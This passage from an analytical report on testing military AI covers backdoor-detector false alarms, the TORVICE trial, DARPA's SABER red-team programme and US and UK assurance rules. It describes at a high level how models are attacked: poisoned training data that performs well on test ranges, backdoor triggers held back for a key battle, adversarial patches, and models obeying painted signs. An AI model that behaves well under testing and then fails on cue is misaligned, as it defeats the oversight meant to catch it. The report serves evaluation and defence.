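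Fewer false alarms would help more, but a low false-alarm rate is hard to prove. For half the alarms to be right, the rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.9%. A TrojAI test set of 144 models contains about 72 clean ones, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. The AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold the buyer chooses, because it averages over all possible thresholds.

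The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page, updated in August 2026, offers more clean models for such tests, left over from TrojAI, with a warning that they might be poorly trained. Poorly trained models were a major source of false alarms during the programme, so a buyer who calibrated a detector on the leftover models could get a misleading result.

Of the 892 models that pass in the example, one has a backdoor, so testing reduces the risk for a model that passes from 1% to about 0.1% if the backdoors resemble those in the tests. The 90% detection rate does not hold against an attacker who adapts the backdoor to published detectors before delivering the model.

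A buyer can also reduce the risk before running any detector by checking where the data and the starting model came from and who could change them. Reese and colleagues recommend combining these checks with filters on the model's inputs and monitoring in service. If better control of suppliers cut the number of backdoored models from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the buyer would receive nine fewer backdoored models per 1,000, although fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would then indicate a real backdoor.

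## Red teams against robots in the field: TORVICE and SABER

A model that passes every inspection before delivery may still fail on a moving vehicle when an enemy jams the vehicle's receiver and dazzles its cameras. Defence ministries can look for such failures with a red team, a group authorised to act as the adversary. Australia, Britain and the United States, which share military technology under their AUKUS pact, tested robotic vehicles in a similar way in 2023. DARPA has since begun a more ambitious programme that also attacks the vehicles' machine-learning models.

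### Five vehicles in South Australia

The 2023 trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), ran from 4 September to 5 October at the Cultana Training Area. Britain sent two Viking unmanned ground vehicles. The United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system the US Army had developed, a spokesperson for Britain's defence laboratory told Janes (2024). The vehicles were unarmed. According to Army Recognition, they stood in for self-driving launchers of long-range weapons and for other ground robots.

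Australian scientists played the enemy, subjecting the vehicles to simulated electronic warfare, to lasers that can blind a camera, and to interference with position, navigation and timing signals such as GPS. The vehicles meanwhile had to complete their missions and stay connected to their network.

The Australian Department of Defence (2024) announced that the partners had "successfully demonstrated" the use of autonomy and AI to test resilience. This means the trial took place as planned, not that the vehicles withstood the attacks. The public announcements omit how many missions the vehicles completed, with or without interference, and which attacks did the most harm. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) gives the trial's purpose as identifying and resolving vulnerabilities. Finding failures would have served that purpose, and would also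 be a good reason to keep the results secret.

TORVICE followed a first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy in Britain in April 2023, according to Army Technology's *AUKUS trial tests autonomous robotic vehicles in South Australia*. In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they would bring resilient and autonomous AI into national programmes during 2024. The announcements don't describe a later trial in the series or explain whether the results from Cultana influenced the ministers' plan.

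The attacks in these accounts target sensors and radio signals. They would also affect many vehicles without machine learning, so TORVICE provides little evidence about weaknesses specific to learned models, such as vulnerability to adversarial patches and poisoned data.

### Why DARPA wants attacks outside the laboratory

DARPA opened Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to proposals in March 2025 as a successor of sorts to GARD, its programme on defending image models. The programme's premise, according to its web page, *SABER*, is that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks on a battlefield remain largely unknown.

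DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory attack results as an upper bound because laboratory researchers usually control a model's input and often have its weights. It calls for research on how close attacks in the field come to that bound.

The teams that printed patches for cars in Australia and for a Jeep in California worked outdoors, but they tested detectors on video, and no vehicle had to act on the detections. Decoys are used in operations in Ukraine, but nobody has published a controlled measurement of their effect on a model.

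The term "upper bound" is more doubtful, because a laboratory result for one method does not limit what several methods can do together. For example, an adversarial patch that fails because its designer guessed wrongly about the model might work if an intruder had copied the model first. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, similarly says that researchers know various ways to attack AI but have not fully explored how an adversary could combine them to cause real harm.

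### The route of an attack and its effect

SABER's red team will use physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE. Physical techniques change the scene, for example with a printed pattern. Adversarial AI covers the calculations that make such a pattern effective against a model. Cyber techniques reach data or software through computers, and electronic warfare uses emissions to corrupt what a sensor records. DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that leads to an effect on the AI.

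DARPA separates the attack vector, which is the route, from the attack effect, which is what happens to the system. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide deck for prospective contractors, arranges the combinations in a grid. The table gives an example of each.

| Route | Effect on the AI (in scope) | Conventional cyber or electronic effect (out of scope) |
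|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic warfare | An intruder changes a model's weights so that the vehicle steers wrongly | An intruder takes over the steering directly |
| AI techniques | A calculated pattern makes a model miss an obstacle | AI helps an attacker to plan ordinary jamming |

Breaking into a server to relabel training images is in scope because the break-in is only a means of damaging the model. Stealing a model's weights to prepare a later attack is also in scope.

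Without this rule, the red team could stop the vehicle by jamming a radio link or disabling a motor, and the exercise would reveal nothing about the model. But a real enemy will use whatever attack is easiest. SABER can therefore show how much risk the AI adds, but a vehicle that does well in its exercises might still be easy to stop by other means.

False satellite signals seem to be in scope if they cause errors in a learned component that estimates the vehicle's position, but probably not if they only disrupt a conventional autopilot. TORVICE's navigation attacks could therefore be in or out of scope, depending on the software in each vehicle.

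In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that defenders have concentrated too much on the model. Shipp and colleagues made the same criticism of research in 2020. Bastian's slides mark eight weak points for an example drone, starting with the scenes its training data come from. In one of DARPA's examples, an intruder poisons a store of training data so that the model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges.

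### What the red team knows

Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines these into a shared toolkit. The owners of the vehicles supply and operate them. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. DARPA notes that the programme's main score reflects this team's performance more directly than the contractors', so the team will in effect be measuring its own performance.

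Bastian's eventual aim is software that takes a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try. For now, people choose the attacks, so the results depend on their skill.

According to the call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, ready-made backdoors or model weights before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the experiments will cover white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the system. The two documents are compatible only if the organisers reveal more in some runs than in others.

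Comparing those runs could be the most useful part of the programme. If SABER's attacks work nearly as well with little access as with full access, RAND's objection that attackers need to know too much does not hold for this kind of vehicle. If the attacks work only when the team has the model's weights, protecting the model from theft or capture becomes the most valuable defence.

SABER does not develop defences or make the vehicles more robust, according to DARPA's answers to contractors, although the red team will pass on what it finds. The vehicles' owners will also have no ongoing exchange with the red team during the experiments. In wartime, defenders would retrain their models and change their tactics, so the exercises may make some attacks look more durable than they are.

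### A ground vehicle and a drone

In the first exercise, an unmanned ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to a goal. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed by misleading its perception software. DARPA expects the vehicle to have cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The agency told contractors they would need to consider effects on several sensors at once.

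One contractor's question assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER began in 2021 and produced software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle without GPS or a prepared map. False satellite signals would do little against such software, so the red team would have to deceive the cameras and lidar.

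Four RACER vehicles worked as a group to scout an area and find a simulated target in a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A person had to approve any engagement. The article mentions no attack on the vehicles' models. SABER plans to test vehicles that operate independently, so it will probably not show whether one deceived vehicle can mislead the rest of a group.

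The second exercise uses a small helicopter-type drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission. It has a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor, and its software is meant to finish the mission after jamming cuts off the pilot. Jamming also led Ukrainian manufacturers to turn to onboard guidance. The red team will try to redirect the drone by manipulating the data its software relies on, which should show whether protecting the drone against jamming has made it vulnerable to another kind of attack. The measure is the share of missions that succeed.

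Bastian chose two different systems, hoping that methods that work on both will also work on others. An attack can reach the drone from any direction, while the ground vehicle follows more predictable paths. Both exercises exclude generative AI, and DARPA tells contractors to assume a small model that classifies what the sensors record. Drones that can read and obey a written sign, like those in the *CHAI* experiments, are therefore outside the programme.

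Average speed is a convenient but incomplete measure for the ground vehicle. An attack that sends the vehicle quickly in the wrong direction might hardly change its average speed. A vehicle that slows down because its sensors give conflicting readings will score badly even if slowing down is right. Bastian's slides also list safety and navigation among the things an attack can affect, but speed remains the main measure.

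### Eight experiments in two years

SABER lasts 24 months. The first four months are for preparation, the last two are for writing up the results, and the exercises in between take nine months each. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA told contractors to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

The calendar dates in the table assume that the programme's first month was February 2026, when two of its contracts began. DARPA has not published these dates.

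| Experiment | Ground vehicle | Drone | Target for the red team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 5 (June 2026) | Month 14 (March 2027) | Sets the baseline |
| Second | Month 7 (August 2026) | Month 16 (May 2027) | 10% above the baseline |
| Third | Month 10 (November 2026) | Month 19 (August 2027) | 20% above |
| Fourth | Month 13 (February 2027) | Month 22 (November 2027) | 40% above |

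Nine months is enough time for data poisoning, which would hardly fit in a one-week trial. Each exercise has a working copy of the model's retraining system. DARPA does not guarantee that the owners will train on the red team's poisoned data, but it says it will test poisoned data pipelines.

In the first experiment the government team uses only existing tools, and in later ones it gets the contractors' new tools. The comparison is meant to test Bastian's hypothesis that a red team with the latest PACE techniques can assess a system more effectively than one without them. But by the ninth month the team will also know the vehicle much better, so its score could rise even if the new tools added nothing. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the two causes, but DARPA's plan doesn't include one.

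### The score for a red team

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness with

*R* = 1 / (θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 8 km/h under attack, *P* is 0.4. *T* is the time the team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and *C* is the cost. The organisers will rescale *T* and *C* to between 0 and 1, using results from the first experiment of each exercise. The weights θP, θT and θC set the importance of performance, time and cost, and add up to 1.

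Suppose *P* is 0.4, *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then

*R* = 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5

A higher *R* means a more effective red team. The lowest possible score is 1, when the attack does no harm and takes the maximum time and money. *R* grows without limit as all three quantities approach zero.

If the baseline were 2.5, the final target would be 3.5, and the sum in the denominator would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.286. The team could reach that target by slowing the vehicle from 8 km/h to about 3.4 km/h, which would cut *P* from 0.4 to about 0.17. It could also leave the speed unchanged and cut the attack's time and cost by 57% each. Either would count as a 40% improvement, although the second would make the attack no more damaging.

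The formula can even give an attack that does nothing about the same score as one that does serious damage. With these weights, an attack that leaves performance unchanged at *P* = 1 and takes almost no time or money scores about 2. An attack that cuts performance by 90% but needs 0.9 of the maximum time and cost scores exactly 2. DARPA says it designed the measure to bring out a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack, but readers can see those trade-offs only if DARPA publishes *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

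*C* also measures what the attack cost the red team. A contractor with security clearances and American salaries may spend much more than an enemy would on the same attack, or much less. DARPA told bidders that research costs would also affect the score, although an enemy who copies a published method avoids most of these costs.

Chance could easily produce a change as large as the smaller targets. If a drone succeeds in 80% of missions normally and in 8 out of 20 under attack, *P* is 0.5 and, with the same *T*, *C* and weights as before, *R* is 2.22. One more failed mission under attack would raise *R* by about 7%, and two would raise it by 16%. The 10% target lies between these, and a change in the wind could cause one or two missions to fail.

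### A reversed ratio and a misnamed risk

Bastian's slides define *P* as *N*/*B*, where *B* is the system's performance without an attack and *N* is its performance under attack. But in the table for the two exercises, *N* is a "negative system metric", which for the drone means the share of missions that fail.

Both definitions lead to the ground vehicle's reduced speed, but they give opposite results for the drone. Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 80% of its missions, and *T*, *C* and the weights are the same as before.

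| Attack | Missions that succeed | *P* if *N* is success under attack | *R* | *P* if *N* is the failure rate | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Strong | 20% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

With the failure rate, the weak attack gets the better score, and *P* rises above 1 if more than 80% of missions fail. DARPA's call for proposals, published on the day of Bastian's presentation, defines *P* as performance under attack divided by performance without attack, with a value between zero and one. The entry in the slides is therefore most likely a mistake, and the drone's score should use its success rate both with and without an attack.

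The other difficulty, which is harder to explain away, is that 1/*R* falls when the red team finds a more damaging, faster or cheaper attack. Bastian nevertheless calls 1/*R*, which is the sum in the denominator of *R*, "a proxy measure for operational security risk". In the example above, it falls from 0.4 to 0.286 when the red team reaches its final target. If 1/*R* measured risk, the better attack would have made the vehicle 29% safer.

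1/*R* would make more sense as a rough measure of resistance, since it is high when the vehicle keeps its performance and attacks are slow and expensive. *R* itself would then be closer to a measure of risk. Bastian's version could be defended if somebody fixed the weaknesses a friendly team found, since that would make them less dangerous, but SABER doesn't measure repairs. The call for proposals leaves the claim about risk out of its section on the metric.

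Even *R* would be an incomplete measure of risk, because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to attempt an attack and what the army would lose if the attack succeeded. It is also unsuitable for ranking the two vehicles, because the organisers will rescale time and cost separately for each exercise and may change the weights. A drone that allows an *R* of 3 might not be more vulnerable than a ground vehicle that allows 2.5.

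### Contracts, and no public results

DARPA had expected work to begin in early November 2025, but the first known contracts started three months later. HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists an award to Lockheed Martin of up to $4,699,075, running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists a contract with BAE Systems for the same period and 51 bids in the competition. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reprints the official notice of BAE's award, worth $3,888,370. According to the notice, DARPA will reimburse costs instead of paying a fixed price because the research is too uncertain for a cost estimate.

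Kitware, which also built tools for the Pentagon's AI testers, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract on 4 May (Kitware, 2026). It leads work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests with a partner, Scientific Systems Company. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and there may be others. The public records do not identify the contractor responsible for the shared toolkit.

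SABER looks for weaknesses in military AI but does not fix them, though some of the coverage suggests that it does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) has "defend" in its headline but describes tools for finding vulnerabilities. Kitware also speaks of protecting against attacks, then describes its work as developing them. Any protection will have to come from the vehicles' owners, or from the organisations to which DARPA hopes to pass the methods, including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

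No SABER results are public as of early October 2026. If the programme has kept to the schedule above, the red team has attacked the ground vehicle twice, in June and August. The lack of public results is weak evidence about how those experiments went, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

There is therefore no public evidence of how much an attack on a real off-road vehicle's models slows it down, how often such an attack makes a drone fail its mission, or whether combining physical, cyber and electronic means achieves more than the best of them alone. No one has published a test of whether the attacks still work after the owners have retrained their models, and SABER's plan contains no commitment to run one.

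## United States rules for testing and approving autonomous systems

SABER's red team looks for weaknesses in a vehicle's models, but other officials decide whether the vehicle enters service. For American weapons, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive applies to the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, and covers weapons from design to use in combat.

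### The order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 version of the directive is probably still in force, although the deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. President Donald Trump had ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

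In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. In April it revised its doctrine for choosing targets that way, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

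### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary in charge of research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary in charge of acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

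Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some autonomous weapons that attack only equipment. These include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, or that protect unmanned vehicles on operations. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

Whether a weapon needs the review depends on who selects the target, not on how much machine learning the weapon contains. If the United States fielded a drone like those in Ukraine that follow a vehicle the pilot has marked, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the review. A Hornet that flies to an approximate area and finds its own targets probably would need it, although a decoy could mislead either weapon.

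An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define how much change requires a new review. If developers retrain a model every week, as some observers think the war in Ukraine requires, the model could eventually differ substantially from the approved version without any single update being large enough to need a review.

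Outsiders cannot easily check how the reviews work. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, as reported in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The U.S. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and to include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver.

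### Countermeasures in the text

The directive calls for verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. It also calls for realistic trials during development and in operational conditions. Together these must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator.

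The services must also design any AI in a weapon to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". This is stricter than requiring a high average score, but the directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. It leaves the under secretary for research to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, including the many unmanned systems that armed forces use only as sensors. Yet a reconnaissance drone that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher could cause a wrongful strike by another weapon.

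### The rules beneath the directive

According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the instructions and manuals below the directive set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The most important manual for AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike the directive, it also applies to unarmed systems.

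Security has its own guidance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the Pentagon's general process for managing computer security risks to AI. Version 2 is dated 14 July 2025, and a Department of War website still listed it a year later. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

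Congress added requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a subtitle on AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's machine-learning systems and a report on threats. According to Legis1, the policy was due within 180 days and must cover poisoned data, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* deals with physical and computer security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys.

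| Rule | What a programme must produce | Who checks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Test evidence and a legal review, plus two requests for approval if the weapon needs senior review | Senior officials, and the operational test office for programmes it oversees | Yes, for weapons, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver |
| Manual 5000.101 | A data plan, and plans and results for operational tests | The service's own test agency, and the operational test office for programmes it oversees | Yes, though some tests are optional |
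| Tailoring Guide | An assessment of AI risks as part of the system's security approval | The official who authorises the system to operate | Not by itself, but the underlying instruction is |
| Section 1512 | Whatever the new policy requires | Congress, through a report due on 31 August 2026 | On the Pentagon directly, and on programmes through the policy |
| Section 1513 | Security measures by suppliers, in proportion to cost | Probably contracting officials | On suppliers, once it is in their contracts |

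Guidance can become binding when an instruction refers to it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers of proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the Tailoring Guide's requirements. They must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These rules cover the tools that help write a drone's software, but not the model that recognises vehicles.

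Congress has not finished the act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft would regulate autonomous weapons in some detail. The House draft would order the Pentagon to update its directive to address many of the same issues. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not agree on a final text, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

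### What testers must do and what they may do

Manual 5000.101 separates four sets of data. Developers fit the model to training data and adjust its settings with validation data. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves. It must share no examples with the other sets, include unfamiliar conditions, and allow for false or faulty inputs.

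Keeping this set secret stops a supplier from training the model to pass, but the set may still contain no attacked images. Even if it does contain some, an average score can hide the model's failures on them. In a set of 1,000 images with adversarial patches in 20 of them, a model that gets every ordinary image right and every patched one wrong still scores 98%. Testers need to report the score on attacked images separately.

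The manual does not clearly require testing the model against attacks. It gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what test methods should measure. Its more detailed list of model tests includes performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks", but that list begins with "may include". Tests of the model inside the complete system are mandatory and must examine the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities, but a team that never attacked the model might not know which vulnerabilities to examine. A test agency that wants to attack the model has good support in the manual, but a programme short of time could use the optional wording to justify leaving those tests out.

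The manual also excludes some of the most relevant technology. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore does not cover a flight controller like ARMOR, which learned by trial and error, or drones that use a vision-language model and might follow instructions on a painted sign. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual when test methods for these systems mature.

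### A reconnaissance drone on its way into service

Suppose the US Army wants a small, unarmed drone that patrols roads and reports military vehicles. Someone must first write its requirements. If they require the drone to find 90% of vehicles in daylight but don't mention camouflage, adversarial patches or false navigation signals, it may not end up robust to them. Testers could still try those attacks, but the drone could fail and still meet its requirements.

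The programme then writes a master plan or strategy for its tests, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024). It also writes the data plan, which must record the origin and history of the training data. This record is a useful check against poisoning if the Army or its contractor collected the images. But if the contractor started from a public model, even good records of the later training would not reveal a backdoor in the original weights.

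During developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) cover this stage. Testers can attack the model most cheaply at this point, for example with altered images from JATIC's tools. If the attacks succeed, the team can retrain the model or add a second sensor before the Army orders thousands of drones.

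Security specialists examine the drone's computers and radio links. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a manual on cyber testing during development came out in early 2026. Splitting the work between security and image teams creates another way to miss an attack. The security team may check that no intruder can replace the model file, and the image team may check accuracy on ordinary photographs, while each assumes the other has tested adversarial patches.

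According to a Department of War announcement, the Pentagon's newer approach to computer security combines tests based on known threats with reuse of earlier assessments across systems. Reusing an assessment makes sense for a radio that several drones share, but it is riskier for an image model, because a change of camera, altitude or landscape can alter the model's ordinary errors and its weaknesses.

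In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fly the drone in realistic conditions, and a test agency separate from the developer judges the results. The agency has to test the model as installed, because the drone's small chip may need a compressed version, which can behave differently from the one the developers measured. The manual therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression. They should also repeat the attacks on the compressed version.

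Testers will probably jam the radio link and the satellite navigation, since both threats are familiar from Ukraine. A drone could pass those trials and still fail to detect a vehicle under a patterned sheet. An exercise like SABER's could show how such attacks work in combination, but SABER is a research programme and isn't required before fielding. The drone also doesn't need senior review, because it is unarmed. If it isn't on the operational test office's oversight list, the Army can approve it through ordinary procurement channels.

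Under the manual, testing has to continue while the drone is in service and keep pace with new versions of the model. An object hidden by a successful attack will not appear in the list of detections, so the unit has to compare the drone's reports with another source, such as satellite images or a second drone. Each update also needs its own tests, since the enemy may have poisoned the new footage used to train it.

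If the Army adds an explosive charge and an operator selects each target, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and must meet the directive's requirements for resistance to attacks and spoofing. If the drone selects its own targets, senior officials must also approve it twice, unless an exemption applies. All three versions could use the same recognition model, with the same weaknesses.

### Fewer reviewers and a push for speed

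The Pentagon has less capacity to check these steps than it had when the test office issued the manual in December 2024. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The cut left fewer people outside the services to question test plans, though it did not directly cancel trials, because the services' own agencies carry out most operational tests. The promised rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI may also take longer, since the office that wrote the manual now has fewer staff.

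The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar shortages elsewhere. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

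Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers concern the start and end of the process, where the hypothetical drone is most exposed. The office that helps programmes apply the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify who oversees the work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

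At the same time, the Pentagon's priorities have shifted towards speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by KJZZ, calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force". According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

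On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes plans to buy drones in a new way that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In a memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's purchasing powers. They add that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

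### Whether to test longer or field sooner

The argument for speed is that the enemy can adapt. A model that passes a six-month trial may meet camouflage that did not exist when the trial began. West and Strasiser want the Pentagon to use evidence from use in deciding which drones to buy in quantity. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They do not specify in the letter when operational testing will begin.

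Delay also harms troops who lack a defence against drones already attacking them. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may give temporary approval when tests show a low or manageable risk, and other services must reuse the results. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, but the same reasoning could apply to a cheap reconnaissance drone.

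Unmanned systems can also be safer to test because a crash does not kill a crew. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends safety rules for test sites that reflect this difference. Such rules would save time without removing any tests. The House Armed Services Committee says its 2027 bill would allow new regional test centres. These could shorten the wait for a place to fly.

Senator Ruben Gallego urged caution in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) warns that a hurried revision of the directive could endanger American and allied troops. He asks how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

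Although combat is a demanding test, it is a poor way to find hidden weaknesses because an enemy can save an attack or a backdoor's trigger for an important battle. A drone may therefore perform well for months and then fail along with every other drone that carries the same model. Competitions and exercises have the same problem unless organisers include a red team that attacks the models.

The number of trials needed for "sufficient confidence" shows how hard it is to have both speed and certainty. If a drone completes *n* independent missions under one kind of attack without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

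1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system completes 60 test missions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. After 300 missions without a failure, that upper limit falls to 1%. Running 300 missions takes 15 days at 20 a day, so developers who update the model every week will have replaced it twice before the trial ends. The result also applies only to the kind of attack the testers used.

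Testers can reduce the conflict by matching the test to the change. Software can run thousands of digital attacks on an updated model overnight, and testers can reserve field trials for new sensors, new missions or large changes in the model's behaviour. The patches that failed in the California desert showed that digital tests cannot replace flights. But digital tests can catch an update that has made the model easier to fool, and they are quick enough to run on every update.

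Temporary approvals are reasonable if they limit how a system is used and depend on tests that included deliberate attacks on it. For example, a commander could use a new drone for reconnaissance while people confirm its reports, and wait for more evidence before letting its detections direct fire.

### Reliability in the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic, a US developer of generative AI, disagreed over the use of the company's models in autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that today's most capable general-purpose models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose, a position that had more to do with who decides how the models are used than with how often they fail. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and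 Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Trump's June order requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The Pentagon has not yet defined how operational testers should measure those qualities in generative models used in weapons, since Manual 5000.101 does not cover generative models.

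## Britain's JSP 936 and European assurance guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, applies to uses of AI ranging from object detection in surveillance systems to language models for personnel work. It exempts search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software. JSP 936 puts generative models, reinforcement learning and unarmed drones under one set of rules, whereas the American testing manual leaves out generative models and reinforcement learning, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons.

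### Whom the directive binds

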